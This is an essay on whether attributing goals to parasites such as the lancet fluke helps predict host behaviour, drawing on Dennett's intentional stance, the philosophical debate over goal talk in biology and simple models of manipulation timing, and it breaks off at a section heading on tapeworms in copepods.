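# Do parasites "want" their hosts eaten? How well attributed goals predict parasites and trained AI systems

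## What does it mean to say that a parasite wants its host eaten?

Many parasites change the behaviour or appearance of the animals they live in, and some of these changes raise the parasite's own chance of surviving and reproducing. Biologists call this host manipulation. They often describe it in terms of purpose, saying that a worm wants a bird to eat the snail it lives in, or that a fungus wants its spores spread. Worms and fungi have no such thoughts, but biologists can use these purposes to predict what an infected animal will do next, then test the predictions by experiment. People also say that trained AI systems want things, such as a high score, and these descriptions can be tested in the same way. Testing them requires a definite meaning for "wants", which this section develops using the lancet fluke, a standard textbook case of manipulation.

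### From snail to ant to sheep

The lancet fluke (*Dicrocoelium dendriticum*) is a flatworm about a centimetre long. The adults live in the gall bladder and bile ducts of sheep, cattle and other grazing mammals. They reproduce sexually there, which makes the mammal the fluke's final host. The eggs leave in the mammal's dung, which land snails eat. Over 100 species of snail can host the parasite, according to the review *Chronic Wasting Due to Liver and Rumen Flukes in Sheep*. The eggs hatch inside the snail, and over three or four months the parasite multiplies asexually into many new larvae. These move to the snail's breathing passage, become coated in slime, and leave the snail in slime balls.

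*Parasitic Behaviors of the Lancet Liver Fluke* (Kuziel, 2010), a student review from Reed College, reports that ants collect the slime balls for moisture and that a single ant swallows 50 to 100 larvae. The snail and the ant are both intermediate hosts, animals in which a parasite develops before it moves to the next host. The larvae bore through the wall of the ant's crop, a widening of the gullet, and nearly all form cysts in the rear of its body. At least one instead settles in the suboesophageal ganglion, a knot of nerve tissue in the head that controls some of the ant's muscles.

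The ant then climbs a plant, clamps its jaws onto it and hangs there in a muscular spasm, which uninfected ants do not do. In *Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature*, Gasque and Fredensborg (2023) recorded 1,264 ants doing this in a Danish forest. If a grazing mammal eats that part of the plant, it swallows the ant too. The cysts open in the mammal's gut, and the young flukes travel to the bile ducts and mature. If no mammal comes, the ant's jaws unlock and it walks back to the forest floor and climbs again later, depending largely on the temperature.

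In trophic transmission, a parasite enters its next host when that animal eats the current one. The lancet fluke can reach a sheep only this way, because it cannot survive outside the ant. The ant must also be eaten late enough for the larvae inside it to have reached the infective stage, when they can survive in the sheep. Certain fungi also make insects climb plants, but they need to spread their spores, not to have their host eaten. *Parasites that Manipulate Their Hosts* (Thomas, Moore and colleagues, 2007) describes infected insects that die perched near the top, where the wind can carry the spores away.

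### Three ways to predict an infected ant

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of what people do when they assign wants to things that may have no mind. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three prediction strategies, which he calls stances.

Taking the physical stance means finding out what a thing is made of and what acts on it, then applying the laws of physics. A cook who knows what happens to a pot left too long on the burner is using a modest version. For the fluke, this would mean tracing how the larva in the ganglion alters the ant's nerve cells and how those cells lock the jaws. Kuziel wrote in 2010 that nobody yet knew the mechanism, so the physical stance was of little use.

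Someone taking the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that a thing will do what it was designed, or shaped by selection, to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. On this stance, the job of the larva in the ganglion is to fasten the ant to a plant, so an ant should clamp on if it has a larva there and not otherwise. The stance applies only when the thing is working normally. To predict what a clock pumped full of liquid helium will do, in Dennett's example, one has to go back to physics.

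The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and desire, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett thinks this works on people nearly all the time, on most other mammals, on chess computers, and even on clams, which stay shut until "convinced" that danger has passed.

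To apply this to the fluke, we assume that it is rational and wants to reach a sheep's bile ducts. We also assume it believes that it is inside an ant, that sheep eat grass but leave ant nests alone, and that it will die if the ant dies. Such an agent would get the ant up onto the grass, keep it alive there, and bring it down again when staying up threatened to kill it. An agent that wanted only to scatter spores would have less reason to keep the ant alive once it was in place. The Danish forest contains both kinds of parasite. The fungus *Pandora formicae* at first makes ants bite onto plants much as the fluke does, so Gasque and Fredensborg touched each ant to tell the infections apart. Ants with flukes stirred slightly, while ants with the fungus stayed motionless. An observer who assigned these two goals would expect a difference of this sort, although the researchers already knew about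 it.

The step of attributing beliefs works badly for the fluke. Dennett's rule is to credit a system with the relevant truths that its experience so far has made available to it. A larva in an ant's head has had no experience of sheep, so the rule leaves it with almost no useful beliefs. In practice, biologists substitute their own knowledge of the life cycle for the fluke's beliefs. *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow, 2014) makes a parallel complaint about treating natural selection itself as an agent, which is that Mother Nature's "beliefs" play no role in the predictions because she simply does what she desires. Much the same seems true of the fluke, since observers predict its behavior from the goal they attribute to it and what they know about ants and sheep.

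Dennett counts any system as a true believer if the strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour, though a thermostat only barely qualifies. One can use the strategy without accepting this. An attributed goal is one that an observer assigns to a system in order to predict its behaviour, without claiming that the system represents the goal internally.

The recipe may be too easy to satisfy, a problem Dennett addresses with the example of a lectern. We can say that a lectern in a lecture hall believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, and we can then correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the observer already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Talk about parasites runs the same risk. Someone who watches an ant clamp onto a grass blade and then says that the fluke wants the ant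 eaten has predicted nothing. The attribution starts to be useful when it lets the observer predict something they did not already know, such as the hour at which the ant will let go.

### A reason that nobody has in mind

Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest. This keeps the nest clean, which is a good reason to do it, but the ant is only responding to a chemical cue from the corpse and has no idea of hygiene. Dennett calls this kind of reason a free-floating rationale, meaning a reason that exists for a trait although nobody has it in mind. In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, Dennett (1983) proposed the intentional stance as a working method for students of animal behaviour, and said that nobody had appreciated the reasons it uncovered, unless one wants to say that Mother Nature did. The infected ant's climb also has a free-floating rationale, because sheep eat grass and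 the climb helps the fluke get into a sheep, but neither the ant nor the fluke is aware of this.

The blog essay *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (2015) objects that the notion is an "unhelpful reification", meaning that it treats a pattern as a thing. The objection has some merit, because the rationale is not an extra cause alongside the history of selection, and a biologist who knew that history in full would gain nothing by adding it. The rationale seems harmless enough as shorthand for the history, though philosophers dispute even this, as *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) recounts.

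In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett concedes that selection, unlike planning, can only filter. Selection will favour a suitable variant if one turns up, but nothing makes it turn up. In his example, snails castrated by a fluke may or may not evolve the best available response, which a theorist might predict. They may instead die out and take the parasite with them. So anyone who reasons from a parasite's goal to the cleverest means of reaching it should expect to predict some tricks that no parasite has.

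The ant does the climbing, but the fluke gets the benefit. This is puzzling if an animal's traits, its phenotype, are the product of its own genes. The biologist Richard Dawkins resolved the puzzle in 1982 with the idea of the extended phenotype, which *Extended phenotype in evolutionary medicine* (Valentino and Greenspan, 2019) explains as the effects of a gene on an organism whose own cells do not contain that gene. On this view, the ant's grip on the grass can be part of the fluke's phenotype, just as the fluke's suckers are, and selection among flukes can shape it.

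"The fluke wants the ant eaten" can be translated into a claim about past selection. Among the ancestors of today's lancet flukes, some carried heritable variants that made infected ants more likely to be on a plant when a grazing mammal ate it. Those variants left more descendants than the alternatives did, which is why today's flukes carry them. *Survival of the feces*, a study of a lungworm in cane toads, likewise describes manipulation as a matter of leaving more offspring than members of the same species whose effects on the host are less specific. The claim is about competition among flukes, and it doesn't involve a future sheep or a contest between fluke and ant.

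It also clears up whose want this is. The larva in the ganglion loses the ability to infect a mammal, as Kuziel explains, so it dies without offspring while its companions in the ant's rear go on to the bile ducts. If wants belonged to single larvae, this one would want something that does it no good. When experimenters moved all the larvae from one ant into separate ants, every one settled in the head, so the larva that does this is not a special kind. The variant that spread makes a larva settle in the head when no other larva is there. It could spread because the companions that benefit tend to carry it too.

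Some rough arithmetic gives a sense of how little gain this requires. Let p be the chance that an ant delivers its larvae to a mammal without manipulation, m the chance with it, n the number of larvae in the ant, and r how closely they are related, from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones. The larva in the head gives up its own chance, p. Each of the other n − 1 larvae gains m − p. A standard result in evolutionary theory, Hamilton's rule, holds that a costly trait spreads when the benefit to relatives, weighted by relatedness, exceeds the cost. Here that means

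r × (n − 1) × (m − p) > p

If the 50 larvae are all clones, manipulation has to raise the chance of delivery by only about 2 per cent of its former value. If their relatedness, r, is 0.1, the figure is about 20 per cent. Low values are possible because larvae in the same slime ball may come from different parents. This calculation leaves out the danger to the ant, which is more exposed at the top of a grass blade than in the nest. Kuziel describes a model that includes this danger, in which more effort at manipulation brings smaller and smaller gains in transmission while the disadvantages keep growing. The best level of effort is the one at which the gains exceed the disadvantages by the most. So even in the fluke's own terms, "wants its host eaten" cannot mean that more manipulation is always better.

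### Three claims in one sentence

People who say that a parasite wants its host eaten may mean that the host's behaviour helps the parasite, that selection favoured the behaviour because it helps the parasite, or that the parasite has machinery that steers the host. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The benefit to the fluke is inferred. An ant on a grass blade is surely more likely to end up in a sheep than an ant in its nest. A direct test would compare how often grazers swallow infected and uninfected ants, but the blog post *snail tentacles* (2009) remarks that this is not the ideal system for collecting such data. Fourteen years later, Gasque and Fredensborg still write that the hours of biting "presumably" coincide with grazing. The inference is strong, though, because the fluke has no other route into a grazer. For other parasites, there is evidence closer to a count. Thomas and colleagues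 cite a tapeworm of freshwater fish, *Ligula intestinalis*, as the first field evidence. Cormorants, its final hosts, often caught infected fish, while fishermen were more likely to catch uninfected ones.

The claim about selection is that the behaviour exists because it helped the parasite. Thomas and colleagues call this the manipulation hypothesis and list several alternatives. The change could be an accident of infection or the host's own adaptation for limiting the damage. The parasite could also have inherited the effect from an ancestor, in which case it may or may not still benefit the parasite. Poulin and Thomas (1999) add that animals that already behave oddly may be the ones that pick up parasites, and that only experimental infection can rule this out. A mechanism that evolved because it helped a parasite in one host can also have effects in another host that do not help it. *Toxoplasma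 gondii*, a single-celled parasite whose final hosts are cats, may be an example. It reduces rats' fear of cats. In people, infection is associated with slight changes of personality, which do nothing for the parasite because cats do not normally eat people. Thomas and colleagues suggest that these changes may come from mechanisms that evolved for use on rodents, or may just be damage.

The larva sits in one of the ant's nerve centres, which suggests that it may control the ant's behaviour directly. But Kuziel warns that a parasite's secretions may serve to hold off the host's immune system and disturb its behaviour only as a side effect. Some older relatives of these ants sleep clamped to the top of a grass blade, so the larva may only reactivate a dormant behaviour. Parasites can exploit a host's behaviour with very little machinery of their own. The pinworm, a gut parasite common in children,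 lays its eggs around the anus and causes an intense itch there. The child scratches and gets eggs on its fingers. Selection may well have favoured the itch, but the scratching is the child's own reflex, and the worm never goes near the brain.

The intentional stance does not require a claim about the machinery that produces behaviour. Dennett separates two ideas that people confuse. The first is that talk of beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in behaviour, and the second is that a matching pattern inside the head produces it. One can accept the first and doubt the second. If infected ants are up on the grass when grazers feed and down again when the heat would kill them, their behaviour has the pattern regardless of what the larva secretes.

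The stance can also work on things that selection did not shape. An electrician told Dennett that he had protected a water pump by supposing that lightning wants the best way to ground. But selection is the main reason to expect the stance to work on a fluke. Dennett gives a similar reason for people, saying that evolution has shaped them to want, on the whole, what they ought to want. Without such a history, an observer would have little reason to expect a goal inferred from past behaviour to predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

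The stance still depends on a claim closely related to the one about benefit. The ant has to behave as it would if something were steering it into a sheep, and it has to do so in more situations than the one that gave the observer the idea. The prediction can hold even after the parasite stops benefiting. If a farmer sold the flock, the infected ants would presumably keep climbing. But the prediction would be less accurate if they climbed just as readily in the midday heat, or before the larvae inside them could survive in a sheep.

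## Does talk of goals help biologists, and how could that be tested?

Biologists attribute goals to parasites, genes, cells and whole animals. Philosophers call this agential thinking, which means describing evolution or its products as agents that choose means to ends. Some biologists credit it with many of their ideas, while some philosophers think it misleads people. Both groups accept that its results matter, but neither has counted them. A count looks feasible for parasites, because a claim about what a parasite wants usually implies something about the host that researchers can check.

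### The missing list of bad examples

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith criticized talk of goals in a 2009 book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Godfrey-Smith granted that thinking about "little agents with agendas" can help people find ideas, but called it "something of a trap" because it is hard to stop thinking that way. As Veit recounts, the worry is partly about psychology. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched two triangles and a circle move around a screen described the shapes' motives. An agenda makes sense of a fact in a way that a list of causes does not, and someone used to explaining things by agendas will sooner replace one agenda with another than explain the fact without one. Godfrey-Smith called this "Darwinian paranoia", a term from a 2004 book by Richard Francis for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every outcome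 of evolution.

Dennett, whose intentional stance is the best-known defence of goal talk, reviewed the book in a symposium of the same title, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011). He had expected a "parade of Bad Examples", in which goal talk had led biologists into fruitless research or hidden a simpler truth from them, but found none. Francis did offer many such examples, but Dennett thought that most of them rested on a false choice between studying how a trait develops and studying what it is for. Dennett also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith wrote of cells "dealing with this problem" when explaining his own ideas.

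In reply, Godfrey-Smith conceded that phrase and narrowed his criticism. He objected only to the picture of evolution as a contest between agents, not to selection, adaptation or the study of optimal traits. An argument of principle cannot refute the claim that a method has worked so far and should stay in use. Answering that claim would take a thorough account of the good and bad results of research guided by goal talk, compared with the results of other methods. Godfrey-Smith admitted that his book contained no such account, and Dennett had not supplied one either. The biologist David Queller, another contributor to the symposium, remarked on how often optimality methods seem to work, but that is also an impression.

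Godfrey-Smith did add one example, from a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. Two gene variants, A and B, each make a microbe produce a chemical that helps its neighbours. Microbes with both variants die. Those with A live beside those with B, and those with neither live beside each other. If producing the chemical lowers a microbe's fitness by c and receiving it raises fitness by b, every producer gains b − c and every non-producer gains nothing, so A and B both spread as long as b is greater than c. But no carrier of A helps another carrier of A. Someone who believed that altruism survives only when it helps copies of a selfish gene would find no copies of A among the microbes that A helps, and would wrongly predict that A dies out.

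One could answer that A and B are trading favours, which also treats them as agents. Godfrey-Smith thinks this adds nothing to the facts that the two live side by side and each benefits the other. But a biologist who thought of trade at the outset would have predicted the right outcome. Two people can therefore both reason from goals and reach opposite forecasts, so any fair count has to record which goal the forecaster chose and when.

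### Bacteria that cheat

Veit took up Dennett's challenge and looked for bad examples among microbes. The main one concerns *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that researchers grow in beakers of broth. Its cells normally float separately, but mutants soon appear that make a glue, which keeps daughter cells stuck to their parents. Making the glue takes resources, but the stuck cells can spread across the surface of the broth as a mat, where they get more oxygen. Then other mutants, which microbiologists called cheats, arise inside the mat. They use the oxygen without making any glue to hold the mat together, and they multiply until it collapses.

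A mat whose cells are all glued together has no obvious way to reproduce. In 2010 Rainey and Kerr suggested that the cells without glue, the "cheats", might be its propagules, the equivalent of seeds, since they can leave. Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this in 2014 by comparing a life cycle that included the cheats with one that purged them. The groups did better with the cheats. Veit thinks the solution looks almost obvious in hindsight and suspects that the word "cheat", which sounds like something a group would be better off without, put people off it. The biologist Corina Tarnita has proposed calling the cells "producers" and "non-producers" instead, so that researchers consider more hypotheses.

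This is a reasonable suspicion but weak evidence. Rainey and Kerr called their own paper *Cheats as first propagules*, so the word "cheats" did not stop them from seeing that the cells could act as propagules. Veit admits that it is hard to tell whether the mistake lay in thinking about agents at all or in treating these particular cells as cheats. Anyone who treated the mat as the agent and asked how it might reproduce would have had a reason to look at the loose cells. Veit also has no comparison group of microbiologists who avoided such language and reached the same idea sooner.

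Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *The two languages of science*, credit the image of the selfish gene with leading biologists to selfish DNA, stretches of the genome that promote their own copying without benefiting the organism. They also mention a complaint that images of warfare between microbes misdirected research on the chemicals microbes secrete. More examples could accumulate on both sides without settling whether such images help biologists, because people remember the striking ones.

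### The defence from usefulness

The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2019) argues in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* that what matters is whether thinking about agents leads to testable hypotheses, and that philosophers have been asking the wrong question. Every scientific model contains falsehoods, such as perfectly straight lines or fractions of a rabbit, and scientists accept them if the model is useful. Gardner adds that people who are stumped by a logical problem in abstract form easily solve it when it is about agents with goals. Biologists can also use the best possible value of a trait to predict which of two species should have more of it, without believing that any animal has reached that value.

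David Haig, another evolutionary biologist, makes a more modest claim in *The strategic gene* (2012). He treats genes as agents that benefit from their effects, but regards this as one heuristic among several, better suited to some temperaments and questions than to others. He also separates a gene's functions from its side-effects, which should protect against paranoia. An effect is a function only if variants that lacked it lost out in the past for that reason, judged by the effect's average contribution over many occurrences. All other effects are side-effects, however clever they look. The personality changes associated with *Toxoplasma* infection in people would presumably count as side-effects.

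### Whose goal is it?

Wilson's review of the philosopher Samir Okasha's 2018 book, both titled *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, describes two types of goal talk. Type 1 treats something that selection has produced, usually an organism, as an agent, as in "the fluke wants a sheep." Type 2 treats selection itself as the agent, as in talk of Mother Nature's aims. Okasha accepts much of type 1 but distrusts type 2, which encourages people to imagine that selection is working toward some end.

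Type 1 requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, normally its own fitness (its success in leaving descendants). Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the ant infected with lancet flukes as a case where this unity partly breaks down. The ant forages as if it wanted to live, then spends the night clamped to a grass blade as if it wanted a sheep to eat it. Treating the ant as one agent with one set of aims doesn't make sense of both behaviors.

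Assigning the climb to the fluke solves that problem but raises another, because the larva in the ant's head dies without offspring. Haig's definition of a strategic gene addresses this by grouping the copies of a gene that cause an effect with the copies that replicate better as a result, even if these are in different bodies. The agent would then be the copies in the head larva together with those in its relatives in the ant's abdomen.

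Okasha's condition also shows what attributing a goal adds to attributing a function. Saying that the function of the ant's climb is to get the fluke into a sheep implies nothing about the fluke's other effects. But a goal belongs to the whole agent, so if the fluke has the goal of reaching a sheep, its other effects on the ant should not work against that goal. A fluke that made ants climb but also weakened their jaws would be a poor candidate for an agent. Attributing a goal to the fluke therefore involves a further prediction, which could be wrong.

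Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees, even in people. Some plants carry mitochondrial genes that make them male-sterile, which helps those genes because mitochondria pass down the female line. Okasha says male sterility cannot be a goal of the plant. Wilson replies that one could say the plant "tolerates" it, or has decided on the whole to put up with it. That may be a fair criticism of Okasha, but it makes attributed goals hard to test, because an observer with enough psychological vocabulary can reconcile any behaviour with any goal. The forecaster therefore has to name the agent and the goal beforehand and avoid words like "tolerates" when explaining the result.

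Birch's *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, another review of the book, gives the example of a watch. All its parts serve one purpose, yet nobody finds it useful to ask what a watch wants. Birch suspects that goal talk suits organisms because they are flexible in addition to being well adapted, and so face something like choices. If so, goal talk should help most with parasites whose effects depend on circumstances, such as a fluke whose ant releases its grip when it gets hot. For a parasite that does the same thing to every host at all times, knowing the effect's purpose would be enough.

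### What a goal-based forecast has to beat

Someone who assumes that a worm wants a bird to eat its snail might correctly predict that birds will eat more infected snails than healthy ones. That success gives little support for attributing the goal to the worm, because other explanations of the snail's behaviour lead to the same prediction.

The least interesting of these explanations is that the change in the host is a by-product of illness. Parasites take food and damage tissue, and a weak animal is easier to catch. If illness alone explains the change, it should grow with the damage, and other illnesses that do similar damage should cause it too. The host should also be easier prey for any predator, including those the parasite can't live in.

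Alternatively, the change might be a defence by the host. An insect that moves somewhere warm when it falls ill may harm the parasite by doing so. A defence should benefit the host or its relatives, so hosts should do worse if an experimenter prevents the behaviour. The goal-based forecast is instead that the parasite would do worse.

A third possibility is passive manipulation, in which the parasite benefits from a response that the host already had. A hungry fish may take more risks to feed, whether a worm or a food shortage caused the hunger. If hunger explains the whole change, then extra food should make infected fish cautious again, and underfed healthy fish should become as bold as infected ones. In active manipulation, a specific signal from the parasite steers the host, so infected fish should stay bold even with extra food.

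Passive manipulation is compatible with the parasite's having the goal, which makes it an awkward rival explanation. Selection could favour worms that make fish hungry at the right moment, just as it could favour worms that secrete a drug. A forecast about which animal eats the fish might come true either way. An experiment with food can show how the change happens, but it can refute the goal only if the forecaster had tied the goal to a particular mechanism. The accounts can also both be true, as when a worm makes its host ill and selection then exaggerates one of the symptoms.

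Biologists had a standard for judging such cases well before the exchange between Dennett and Godfrey-Smith. In a 1995 review, *"Adaptive" changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals*, the parasitologist Robert Poulin complained that researchers were too quick to call changes in infected hosts adaptive, and proposed four criteria:

- **Complexity.** A change that involves several coordinated steps is less likely to be an accident than a general slowing down.
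- **Purposive design.** The change should fit its supposed function closely enough that chance is a poor explanation.
- **Convergence.** The case is stronger if similar changes have arisen independently in several lineages of hosts or parasites.
- **Fitness.** Someone must show that the change raises the success of the parasite or of the host.

The lancet fluke does well on the first two criteria, since the ant's climb has several steps and takes place on plants that sheep eat. Convergence offers some support, because the fungus *Pandora formicae* has a similar effect on ants, though there the effect serves to scatter spores. The benefit to the fluke's fitness is still only inferred.

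The criterion of purposive design needs care in a test of goal talk. A biologist who judges that the ant's behaviour looks designed for reaching sheep is relying on the intuition being tested, so that judgement is not independent evidence that the intuition is reliable. Complexity can also mislead, since the pinworm's itch is simple and selection may well have favoured it. The fitness criterion is the hardest to meet but the most useful here, because it requires measuring an outcome that could prove the forecast wrong.

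### Is a cost-benefit model a rival?

A biologist can also make forecasts without saying that an organism wants anything, as in the arithmetic for the larva in the ant's head. Godfrey-Smith approves of this style, in which one describes a population, imagines a mutation and asks what would happen to it. Dennett compares working this way to theorising with both hands tied behind one's back.

Gardner's position implies that the two styles are not really in competition. A trait can only be optimal for something, so a biologist who calculates an optimum already assumes an agent and a goal. Gardner says much the same about groups of clones, where what is best for the individual is also best for the group. He regards both ways of looking at them as valid because they yield the same testable predictions. By that standard, "the fluke wants a sheep" and the inequality for the larva are two ways of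 stating the same prediction, at least while they lead people to expect the same things.

Selection does not always favour the choice that an organism would make if it wanted offspring. Birch discusses a case, originally from the economist Arthur Robson, in which an organism can take a gamble that gives it 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, or one that gives it 1 or 8. If it wants offspring, it should take the first. But suppose the first gamble depends on the weather, so that everyone who takes it in a given year gets the same result, while the second is decided separately for each organism. After one good year and one bad year, the lineage that took the first gamble has multiplied by 9 × 1 = 9. The other lineage, if it is large, has averaged 4.5 offspring each year and multiplied by 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. Selection therefore favours the second gamble, even though it gives fewer offspring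 on average in any one year (4.5 rather than 5).

One can rescue the goal by attributing it to the gene, which "wants" to avoid years that are bad for all its carriers at once. Birch finds this framing helpful. But one needs the arithmetic to know that the goal had to change, which suggests using the two methods for different purposes. Asking what the parasite wants gives a quick forecast, usually of whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. The explicit model shows how large the effect should be and under what conditions it should disappear, and it exposes cases where the quick answer is wrong. When the two methods agree, a correct forecast is not evidence for one over the other.

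An experiment could test whether biologists think of more good forecasts when they start from goals. Researchers could give two groups of biologists the same description of an unfamiliar parasite's life cycle, ask one group what the parasite wants and the other which mutations would spread, and compare their forecasts with data that neither group has seen. Both groups would need the same facts. Queller makes this point with sickle-cell disease, where one gene variant protects against malaria in people with a single copy and causes the disease in people with two. A forecaster who doesn't know this will go wrong with any method, so it would be unfair to blame the failure on goal talk.

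### Forecasts and stories fitted afterwards

Yanai and Lercher recommend using the language of wants to find ideas and plain language to test them. In an example from their own work, they were puzzled that cells turning into sperm switch on thousands of genes, since reading a gene exposes its DNA to damage. They guessed that the cells might want more mutations, because evolution depends on variation. But when they compared the active genes with known variation in human DNA, they found that genes active during sperm formation had fewer mutations than inactive ones. They then concluded that the cells may want fewer mutations, and found signs that a process that repairs genes while they are being read could be responsible.

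The original goal led to one failed prediction. The replacement doesn't yet count as a success, because Yanai and Lercher chose it to fit the data. It could count as one if someone used it to correctly predict a result that nobody had yet looked at. Godfrey-Smith warned about this kind of swapping of agendas, yet the episode led to what looks like a real discovery. Goal talk might rarely produce correct predictions but often lead to fruitful ideas, so people who call it useful should specify which they mean.

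For parasites, a proper forecast would name the agent, the goal, the life-cycle facts the forecaster relies on and the result that would count as a miss, and it would have to be recorded before anyone sees the data. This is impossible for most existing experiments, because they are already published. The next best thing is to work out a forecast from one species and apply it to others whose results the forecaster doesn't know. Even then, the score will probably overstate how well goals predict results, because studies that find the expected result tend to be published more often (publication bias).

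Forecasts can also be right by luck. If each forecast is only "more" or "less", someone tossing a coin will get at least eight out of ten right about 5 per cent of the time. Correct forecasts also differ in how strongly they support the goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worm's goal gives a 90 per cent chance that predators will take more infected hosts than healthy ones, and that plain illness gives an 80 per cent chance. If predators do take more infected hosts, the odds shift towards the goal by a factor of only 1.125 (90/80). Now suppose that the goal gives an 80 per cent chance that infected hosts will be no easier to catch while the worm is still too young to survive in the predator, and that illness gives 20 per cent. If that forecast comes true, the odds shift by a factor of four. This one result is stronger evidence than ten of the first kind, which together would shift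 the odds by a factor of only about 3.2 (1.125 to the tenth power).

### Measuring the size of a change

Experimenters measure very different things, such as the minutes a snail spends in the open or the depth at which a shrimp swims. To compare them, researchers often use an effect size called Cohen's d. It is the difference between the average infected host and the average uninfected host, divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals within a group vary:

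d = (mean of infected hosts − mean of uninfected hosts) / standard deviation

Suppose uninfected snails spend an average of 20 minutes of each hour in the open, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and infected snails spend an average of 27.2 minutes, with the same standard deviation. The difference is 7.2 minutes, so d is 0.72. If the times in both groups are normally distributed, the average infected snail spends longer in the open than about 76 per cent of uninfected snails. If the groups did not differ, the figure would be 50 per cent.

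Infected and uninfected snails still overlap a good deal with an effect of that size. A randomly chosen infected snail will be bolder than a randomly chosen uninfected one only about 69 per cent of the time. The effect size d also doesn't measure how much the parasite gains. Seven extra minutes in the open could help it greatly where birds are hunting, but not where there are no birds.

Researchers need to consider the sign of d before they average results across studies. Suppose a worm needs a bird to eat its snail, but only once the worm has matured. Biologists might expect the worm to make the snail more cautious at first and bolder later. If an experiment finds a d of −0.5 for snails with young worms and +0.72 for snails with mature ones, the simple average is 0.11, and a researcher may conclude that the worm hardly affects its host. The average is 0.61 if changes in the predicted direction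 count as positive.

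## Does the supposed goal predict when the host changes?

A worm that needs a fish to eat its host will die if the fish does so before the worm can infect it. If the worm "wants" to reach the fish alive, the host's behavior should therefore reverse as the worm matures. An infected host should take fewer risks than a healthy one while the larva is immature (predation suppression) and more once the larva is infective (predation enhancement). Illness alone gives no reason to expect this reversal, because its effects should only grow as the parasite does.

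### The best day to leave

The goal also implies when the reversal should happen. A larva that stays longer in its current host can grow and develop more, which may improve its chance of establishing itself in the next one. But the host might die during the extra time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the host survives each day with probability 0.9. The parasite becomes infective on day 11, and its chance of establishing in the next host then rises quickly before levelling off. The value to the parasite of its host being eaten on a given day is the chance that a host alive on day 11 is still alive that day, multiplied by the chance that the parasite establishes.

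| Day | Host still alive | Parasite establishes | Value of being eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 13 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Day 13 is best. In general, if s is the host's daily chance of survival and e(t) is the chance of establishing on day t, waiting another day pays as long as

e(t + 1) / e(t) > 1 / s

Here 1/s is about 1.11. The chance of establishing grows by a factor of 1.2 between days 12 and 13 but only 1.06 between days 13 and 14, so waiting from day 12 to day 13 is worthwhile, but waiting another day is not.

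The best day to leave depends on the host's daily risk of dying. If the host survives each day with probability 0.8, the threshold rises to 1.25 and the parasite should leave on day 12. If the probability is 0.97, the threshold falls to 1.03 and the parasite should wait until at least day 14. A parasite that protects its host should therefore stay longer.

In this example, leaving a day late loses about 5 per cent of the value and leaving a day early about 7 per cent, but leaving two days early loses 31 per cent. Selection would act much more strongly against a very early exit than against a slightly mistimed one, so a switch a day off the calculated optimum is weak evidence against the goal.

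The calculation is simplified in several ways. A parasite can raise the risk that a predator eats its host, but it can't control which day that happens. A larva that leaves later may also have more offspring, in which case e(t) should stand for expected offspring, not just survival. Size may also be the wrong measure of readiness. Benesh and Hafer (2012), in *Growth and ontogeny of the tapeworm Schistocephalus solidus*, note that a larva's size sometimes predicts its later success poorly, so they varied the food of infected hosts and the age of the worms separately.

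### Why protection should evolve more easily

In *When should a trophically transmitted parasite manipulate its host?* (2009), the biologist Geoff Parker and colleagues modelled both parts of the forecast. They concluded that suppression, which makes the host less likely to be eaten, should evolve more readily than enhancement, which makes it more likely to be eaten. Before the parasite can infect its next host, any death of its current host is equally bad for it, so anything that makes the host safer helps if the drawbacks for the parasite are small. Afterwards, the parasite gains only if the right predator eats the host.

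That second condition is demanding because the parasite has to increase the host's risk of being eaten by the right predator by a larger proportion than its risk of dying in any other way. Let g be the daily risk that the right predator eats the host and w the daily risk of every other death. If both are constant and small, the host ends up in the right predator with a probability of about g / (g + w). With g = 0.02 and w = 0.08, that is 20 per cent. Doubling both risks leaves the probability unchanged. If the parasite doubles g and raises w only to 0.10, the probability rises to about 29 per cent, but if it doubles g and raises w to 0.18, the probability falls to about 18 per cent.

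The condition is easier to meet when most hosts die of old age before any predator finds them. A parasite in such a host would usually die with it anyway, so it loses little by also attracting some wrong predators. In *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, Hafer-Hahmann (2026) lists rare predation and short lives among the conditions that favour enhancement in models, and high predation risk among those that favour suppression by immature parasites.

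Someone who reasoned only from "the worm wants to be eaten" would probably have guessed that enhancement was easier to evolve than suppression, and the published record might seem to support that guess. Soghigian, Valsdottir and Livdahl (2017), in *A parasite's modification of host behavior reduces predation on its host*, remark that researchers had reported suppression in only a few systems, although theory suggested that it should be common. Researchers may have missed cases of suppression, because an animal that hides slightly more than usual is harder to notice than one that throws itself at predators. But suppression may also really be rare, and pooled data give it much less support than enhancement.

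### Tapeworms in copepods

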